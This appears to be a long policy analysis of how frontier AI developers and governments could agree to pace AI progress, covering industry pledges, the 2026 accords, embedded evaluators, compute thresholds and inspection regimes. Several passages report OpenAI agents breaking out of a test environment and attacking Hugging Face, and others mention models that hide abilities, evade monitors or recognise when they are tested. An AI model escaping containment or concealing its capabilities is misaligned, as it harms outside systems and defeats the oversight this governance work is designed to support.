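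Pacing would cost developers more than screening orders costs a DNA company, but it would delay their products rather than forbid them. They might accept that if their main competitors had to wait too. If a strong foreign competitor stayed outside the agreement, the agreement would probably fail, as the encryption rules did.

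## What AI developers have promised each other and their governments

Frontier AI developers have been signing safety promises for almost a decade. Few of those promises concern the speed of AI development, but they show how companies behave when a rule becomes a burden.

### The 2017 Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, but the principles did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

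In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the meeting repeated the faults of 1975. The people building the technology again chose the questions, and everyone else was expected to accept the answers. Blue and Hogan also find much of the wording vague or incomplete. The principle on personal data, for instance, covers data that users generate but not data that companies collect about them.

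Many of the original organisers attended a workshop in 2000 that concluded the 1975 approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. That objection applies even more to AI, where several of the people writing principles also ran or funded companies.

The biologists wrote their rules during a pause in their work. In AI the principles came first, and the institute did not call for a pause until March 2023, when it asked for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. By then companies had products to protect, and Vermeer noted that many of the people who signed the call carried on anyway.

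### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were much more specific. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which would set out what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

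On paper, this went further than anything the genome editing summits obtained, because companies in several countries had signed a promise to stop. But each company chose its own threshold for stopping and decided for itself whether it had reached that threshold.

Outsiders can check such promises only in part. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a rubric to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about a similar set of pledges, made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The low scores partly reflect secrecy, since a company may have good security and not disclose it. But secrecy is also a problem for an agreement between competitors, because a company that can't see whether its rivals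 are keeping a promise has little reason to keep its own.

Anthropic made one of the strongest individual pledges. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In early 2026 it revised the policy, dropping the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The revision was probably more honest than keeping a pledge the company did not expect to honour. It also suggests that a developer is unlikely to keep a promise to pause alone once its competitors are close behind.

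OpenAI's framework pledged to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, until the company could build better controls. Whether that pledge applied became a question in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the critical level, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company did restrict researchers' access to one of the models involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

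To its credit, OpenAI did stop for a while, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was following its framework or just dealing with a security breach. He Jiankui had likewise judged his own project against the 2017 criteria, though he had far less excuse for his conclusion.

### Government testing before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the reviews, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and national security. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies for early access to their models. The review remained voluntary, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that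 the White House had shortened it from 90 days in the previous draft to 30.

Testing a model before release has much the same weakness as a journal's refusal to publish a paper, because both happen after most of the work is done. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so officials who waited for a release would not have seen it.

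### The staff statement of July 2026

The first promises about testing did not cover the pace of development. Anthropic raised that subject in June, when it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company had found that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

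On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

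The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not promise to do anything themselves, or ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

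Some signatories wanted more than that. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The statement had to be vague for both him and the more cautious signatories to accept it.

The signatories said they turned to the government because of competition. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. The solution is an agreement under which each company can see that the others are complying.

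Biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA gave up experiments of their own, whereas most of these employees had no power to slow their companies. Their signatures still matter because a company that later broke a pacing agreement would need many of them to do the work.

### The lawmakers' call for a verified pact

On 3 September the sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier developers to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. It would apply until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

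The five lawmakers thought that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and that AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They did not propose a limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. This left the hardest parts to the companies, though it may also have made it easier for them to respond. The lawmakers had no power to impose the framework, but each had already passed an AI law, so developers had some reason to think they would pass another.

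### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) nine days later. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

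He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
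3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, while these evaluators come in at the company's invitation.

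Even so, this is the most useful promise of the year for pacing, because someone working inside the company has a good chance of finding out what its computers are doing. The embryo norm never had a comparable check. But evaluators can check only the promises a company has made, and the first step does not include a promise about speed. The usefulness of this promise will also depend heavily on whether evaluators can publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission.

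Competitors responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order:

| Who | Response on 12 September | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and its AI arm, formerly xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct; "the details need working through" | None |

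Altman made his promise separately, when he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk's agreement was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but it was also the easiest to give. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the companies could agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through.

### The White House Accord

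On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
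2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers models still in training, so it would have applied to the summer's break-ins. This makes the accord better suited to such incidents than a review before release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. But the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says it formalises self-regulation as the government's response to the break-ins. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies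 for "accepting responsibility".

A company could build all four layers and train its next model as fast as before, unless an auditor found a problem and the board chose to wait. Nvidia's signature does not provide the support from a gatekeeper that AI has lacked, because the accord's controls apply to models and Nvidia did not agree to withhold chips from a company that ignored them.

Deadlines arrived about ten weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for the rest:

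| Promise | Who made it | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | At work at Anthropic |
| Internal controls | The six accord companies | An internal team and an outside auditor | Standards due in January |
| Outside auditors | The same six | The board committee | Companies due to hire them by 31 December |
| Board oversight | The same six | Nobody outside the company | Reviews due in January |

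This is quick compared with WHO's registry of genome editing trials, which has been in its pilot phase for nearly seven years. The deadlines also give outsiders something definite to check. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, much as a former business associate may have led He Jiankui's ethics review. Auditors would be more convincing if somebody else appointed them, or if they had to publish their findings.

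### Anthropic's second round

In November Amodei wrote that the embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei added that Anthropic had taken "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hoped to formalise them over time.

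The essay also explains how Amodei thinks one company's restraint spreads to others, a process he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell those companies why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

This norm resembles the one among embryo researchers, with recruits playing the role of journals. It's plausible because companies compete hard for the few people who can do this work. But the evidence is Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The practices that spread this way may also be the ones that demand little of a company. A company can publish a safety report to please a recruit, but it is unlikely to delay a model by six months for the same reason. Amodei concedes that the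 method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is another promise that only the company can judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the promise to stop depends on what Amodei believes, outsiders need to know what evidence would change his mind.

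### Regulatory capture

Sacks had been much less friendly to the companies in September. On the day Amodei's first essay appeared, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their statements were either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves.

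The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones can, and they had other reasons to look cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do, but within weeks the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

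But Sacks's test is unfair to a sincere company. A developer that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone, because it would lose ground while its rivals carried on, so its refusal reveals little about its motives. Its willingness to let outsiders inspect its work is better evidence, because it risks embarrassment and doesn't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has allowed some outside inspection, and OpenAI has promised to.

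Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei from the opposite direction. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Its lead gave it an obvious interest in keeping the companies' ranking unchanged.

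This is close to Kennedy's complaint about the scientists at Asilomar, and it is harder to dismiss here because of the money at stake. Amodei can reply that he is asking for laws as well as promises, and that legislators would decide what the laws contain. The state lawmakers took a similar view when they asked for a pact but refused to treat it as a replacement for government action. Still, Amodei wrote the first outline himself, and whoever drafts a rule usually has considerable influence over its final version.

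### Competition law

Sacks addressed his dare to two companies, which could in principle slow down together. Competition law may prevent this. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, because customers then pay more for less, and a pact to delay new models could look very similar. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

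They are probably both right, because they were talking about different things. A company can take in evaluators or publish its tests without making an agreement with a competitor. Common safety standards are also likely to be fairly easy to defend legally, and the accord's signatories have promised to meet about them with the government's blessing. Pacing depends on a shared limit on how fast each company may advance, which is the most legally doubtful of the three. Companies that want to avoid such a limit can blame the law, at least until a government tells them they may agree to one.

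### The president's resistance

The Trump administration has shown little interest in giving that permission. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law, but they set no date or condition for doing so.

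The administration's conduct has been less consistent than its speeches. Besides suspending Anthropic's most capable models, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities and made the company delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. Nolan describes these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency. The government has held back individual models but has so far not accepted a general rule for doing so.

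This is arguably the worst combination for developers, who face sudden orders they can't plan for and have no assurance that their competitors will face the same ones. A company in that position might prefer a predictable pacing rule, which could partly explain the industry's change of position.

### No matching move in China

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also objected that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. Berkowitz found that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". Amodei accepts much of this, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

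Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own through a government-backed industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for dangers and to be more open about what the models can do, but not to slow down. These promises resemble the ones Western companies had made by then, and they have the same weakness, since the companies largely check themselves.

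Chinese and Western scientists went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The group, which included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The American companies worried about a very similar danger two years later. But the researchers could not bind any company or ministry, just as the Soviet scientists at Asilomar could not bind their military.

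Amodei responds to the objection by proposing to start with the agreements that require the least of each side. He thinks the most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI may improve itself. As a precedent for such a limit, he cites Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. In his view, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would put a country at little strategic disadvantage and might make it much safer.

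The missile comparison only partly supports his argument. Each side could count the other's missiles from a distance, and having a few extra missiles did not help a side build better ones. But an AI developer that cheats on a speed limit may gain a lead that keeps growing.

The two governments have made one small start. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in November. Officials could use it to warn each other after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not require either country to slow AI development.

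## Steps for a cross-border arrangement among AI developers

None of the joint promises AI developers made in 2026 limits how fast they may develop AI. To agree on a limit, they would have to work through much the same problems as the geneticists did, starting with defining exactly what everyone promises not to do.

### Defining the restrained act

Since AI development has no obvious equivalent to the transfer of an edited embryo, developers would probably have to draw the line at some measurement. There are four main candidates:

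| Measurement | When a developer knows it | How a developer could get round a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Use better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | Make the raw model look worse, then train it harder |
| Capability of the finished model | After training | Hide abilities or dispute the tests |
| Share of AI research done by AI | After the research | Argue about what counts as research |

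Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model in their AI laws. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

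backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a limit of 10^26 would have missed some of the best models of the year.

Anthropic has been asking since June for legal thresholds of 10^25 operations instead. That would help for a while. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, cutting the threshold tenfold would make up for about two years of progress.

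In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training a large model, when it learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so a lower number is better.

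Kaplan objects that loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage. He compares two OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as calling loss "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

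Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Both objections are strong. His third objection is that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models misbehave. He cites scores from four Claude models, in which those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. But the best-behaved model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so he treats the evidence as preliminary.

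He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company that wants a low capability score has to sell a worse product or lie. However, the score is available only after training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

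Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute a company spends on making AI more capable. This deals with much of the problem Kaplan disclosed, because a company that needs little compute for its final training run still needs a lot for experiments. They admit it would be simplest to count everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety. In doubtful cases they would count an activity as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting a project does less damage than leaving a loophole.

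The embryo rule suggests basing a limit on an event as well as a number. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind that might work, in which a company that trains a new frontier model would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An evaluator inside the company could check the date of first use in the logs. The wait would slow progress only modestly, because the company could continue its research with older models, but it is still probably the best first rule, with a limit on total compute to follow. If companies start relabelling capabilities research as safety or product work, the rule is already failing.

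### Who convenes the talks, and who has to attend

AI developers would do better with a convener that has some power over those who don't take part. NIH had such power after Asilomar, but the academies that organized the genome editing summits did not.

The companies could organize the arrangement themselves, but Karpf and others already doubt that the industry should police itself, and competition law might restrict their cooperation. The US government could remove that legal risk and has power over most of the leading developers, but Chinese developers would hardly accept it as a neutral host. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen want an international body that represents the whole world. Scher and colleagues would start with a small council led by the United States and China, partly because a small group can change the rules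 quickly.

A reasonable compromise is for the US government to convene the American companies while a separate technical group, with Chinese members from the first meeting, writes the definitions and the methods for checking compliance. A fall in Chinese participation, like the one at the later genome editing summits, would be an early sign of trouble.

Every developer that could take the lead during the planned slowdown has to attend. The number of such developers depends on how far ahead the members are.

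### The arithmetic of slowing down alone

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by L months, meaning that the rival reaches each level of capability L months later. The leader slows to a fraction s of its full speed, and the rival carries on as before. After t months the leader has made st months' worth of progress. The rival has made t months' worth but started L behind, so it draws level when:

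st = t − L, which gives t = L / (1 − s)

By then the leader is t − st months behind where it would have been at full speed, and that always equals L. With a lead of three months:

| Leader's speed | Rival draws level after | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 3 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 3 months |

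A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but it gains no more time in total and gains it later. A month at half speed gains the leader only two weeks, whereas a month's halt gains the whole month. So if a dangerous ability is close, the leader should stop rather than slow down.

The result changes if the rival learns from the leader, such as by studying its published methods or its models' answers. Suppose a share c of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, so that this share slows when the leader does. The rival then draws level after L / ((1 − c)(1 − s)) months, and the total delay becomes L / (1 − c). With a three-month lead, half speed and c = 1/2, the slowdown lasts 12 months and the total delay is six months. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because the rival could keep learning for a while from what the leader had already released.

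Rivals can also shorten the lead by learning from the leader. If a rival steals the files that contain the leader's best model, most of the lead disappears at once. Security is therefore part of pacing, and Anthropic seems to agree. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its files.

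In the same passage, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that six weeks is a long time, so he had some reason to make the leads sound short. But Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, also put the American lead at around six months. They think that if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

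| Who slows down | Nearest rival | Likely value of L |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | A few months at most |
| All the American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 months, perhaps 12 |
| American and Chinese companies | The next country | Perhaps 2 years |

These figures are rough. Comparisons of public models may understate a leader's advantage, since Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Still, the table shows that each wider group gains more time than the one before, which is a clear reason to bring in more members. Anthropic's delay postponed only one stage of one model. If it had stopped all the company's research, it might have used up half of a three-month lead.

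### Gatekeepers that matter to a company

Journals could refuse He Jiankui's paper only after the gene-edited twins were born. A gatekeeper for AI is more useful if it can refuse a developer before training, so the first candidates are chip makers and the cloud providers that rent out chips.

How much these firms can see depends on the size of the training run. An H100, a common AI chip, might manage about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of them at about $500,000 in 2025. A developer that wanted to finish training in 90 days would need roughly:

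| Size of the run | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^24 operations | 320 | $10 million |

A supplier would almost certainly notice an order for 32,000 chips but might not question one for 320. Newer chips do more work each, so the real numbers would be lower. As algorithms improve, suppliers will therefore find it harder to tell a frontier developer from an ordinary customer.

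Cloud providers are probably better gatekeepers than chip makers, because they can stop a job that is already running, while a chip maker can't easily take back what it has sold. But some cloud providers, such as Google, also train frontier models and would be policing their competitors, so somebody else would have to decide when a provider must refuse a customer.

Insurers have no such conflict. Wallach and colleagues count conditions for insurance as a form of soft law, or rules that shape behaviour but aren't legally binding. An insurer could decline to cover a developer that has no outside evaluators, and since the break-ins of 2026 it would have real incidents to base its prices on. Investors are less promising. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertised a total market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares, and people who buy on that basis will not ask the company to slow down. They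 might still ask for evidence that it won't be sued or shut down. Large customers such as banks could ask for the same evidence, provided they have another supplier.

Any of these firms can promise to refuse developers that break the rules. That promise will first be tested when a developer that an auditor has just found in breach places a profitable order. If the supplier fills it, other developers will stop worrying about being refused.

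### Registering training runs

Medical journals got drug companies to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Cloud providers and data centres could do the same with AI developers by refusing to start any large computing job without a registration number. He Jiankui registered his trial only when he needed to publish, so AI developers would have to register before the work begins.

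A useful entry would include the planned compute, the start date, the purpose, the location and the tests the developer will run before using the model. Developers will not want competitors to read all of that, so the public could see only the company, the date and a rough size, while evaluators see the rest. The evaluators would also need to compare the register with the company's actual chip use. Otherwise omissions could go unnoticed, as they can in the genome editing registry, where nobody checks how much is missing.

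Empty fields and late entries in the register would be the first signs that the arrangement was weakening. People should also worry if every company always reports running just below the limit.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the kind of check a pacing agreement would need. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

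METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate was uncertain partly because Anthropic's tests were becoming too easy for its models, and partly because it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

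The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

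That reason is convenient for a company, but it is also a good one, because if Anthropic's rivals learned its methods, they would catch up sooner and any slowdown would gain less time. A pacing agreement therefore can't simply require companies to publish everything. It could require them to show everything to a second group of evaluators, or to a government agency, which would confirm or dispute the first group's conclusion. METR's contract at least let it disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and every evaluator should have the same right.

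Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is more worrying than the removals. Westover and Sheffield's limit would depend on almost exactly that figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own snapshot of how it allocates compute, but this does not replace a figure from an outsider.

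In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a company this close to its own threshold should not be the one to tell the public whether it has crossed it.

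Inspection across several companies is possible. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies approved which private evidence it could use. No Chinese developer took part. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators would be freer to criticise if companies could not choose which evaluators to invite back.

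### Checking limits between states

An American inspector can work at Anthropic with the company's consent, but a government that suspects a secret project in another country needs a stronger check. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe in detail how the United States and China could check each other. They want a halt that might last decades because they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods.

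Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Governments would enforce this in three stages:

1. They locate existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, inspections and informants.
2. They track new chips from the few factories that can make them.
3. They monitor what the chips are doing, and allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

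The 16-chip limit supports the limit on training because 16 H100s, at the speed assumed above, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. To get there sooner, a developer who cheated would have to hide many small clusters and link them, which would give the other side more to find.

The third stage is the least developed, because training is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope devices on the chips will eventually make the distinction without exposing secrets, but for now inspectors would need physical access. Their plan would not rely on governments to declare their own chips, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

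Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise a dangerous model will one day fit on hardware that nobody monitors. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. These restrictions would still be much more intrusive than anything the genome editing summits proposed, because geneticists left laboratory research unrestricted.

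A pacing agreement requires less of states than a halt, so it should be easier to sign, but it may be harder to verify. Under a halt, any large training run is a breach, while under pacing, inspectors have to distinguish a permitted run from one that slightly exceeds the limits. Kaplan's disclosure makes both harder to verify, because a secret project at the frontier may need fewer chips than outsiders assumed. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that better methods could undermine it. If inspectors begin to receive paperwork when they ask for access, the other side should assume a breach.

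### Giving staff somewhere to report

Like He Jiankui's confidants, employees of AI developers will often be the first to know of a breach. They have more to lose by reporting it than his confidants did, because they may own shares in the company and may have signed agreements not to discuss its work.

A developer could set up an internal office to receive reports of breaches, but staff may not trust it when senior managers are responsible for the breach. Embedded evaluators are better first recipients, because they are already on site and understand the work. Reports should also go to at least one body outside the company, so that they aren't lost if the company ends the evaluators' access. For breaches abroad, that body needs a counterpart in the other country. Wallach and colleagues found in 2023 that no comprehensive international register of AI incidents existed, so a cross-border reporting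 system would have little to build on.

Staff also need to recognise a breach. Some of He Jiankui's confidants were unsure about his plans, and an engineer may be just as unsure whether a large job is allowed. If every large job had to display a registration number, an engineer who saw a job without one would have something definite to report and would not need to judge anyone's intentions.

The agreement should require staff to report such jobs, protect them from dismissal and lawsuits, and require investigators to publish their results. If several thousand employees made no reports in a year, fear would be a more likely explanation than perfect compliance. It would be an even worse sign if journalists kept learning of breaches before the reporting office did.

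### Penalties, and when states take over

Scientists improvised their response to He Jiankui, but developers could agree on the order of penalties beforehand:

1. Evaluators publish the breach.
2. Cloud providers suspend the company's large training jobs until it has put things right.
3. The company's own government fines it or suspends its models.
4. Other governments respond if that government does nothing.

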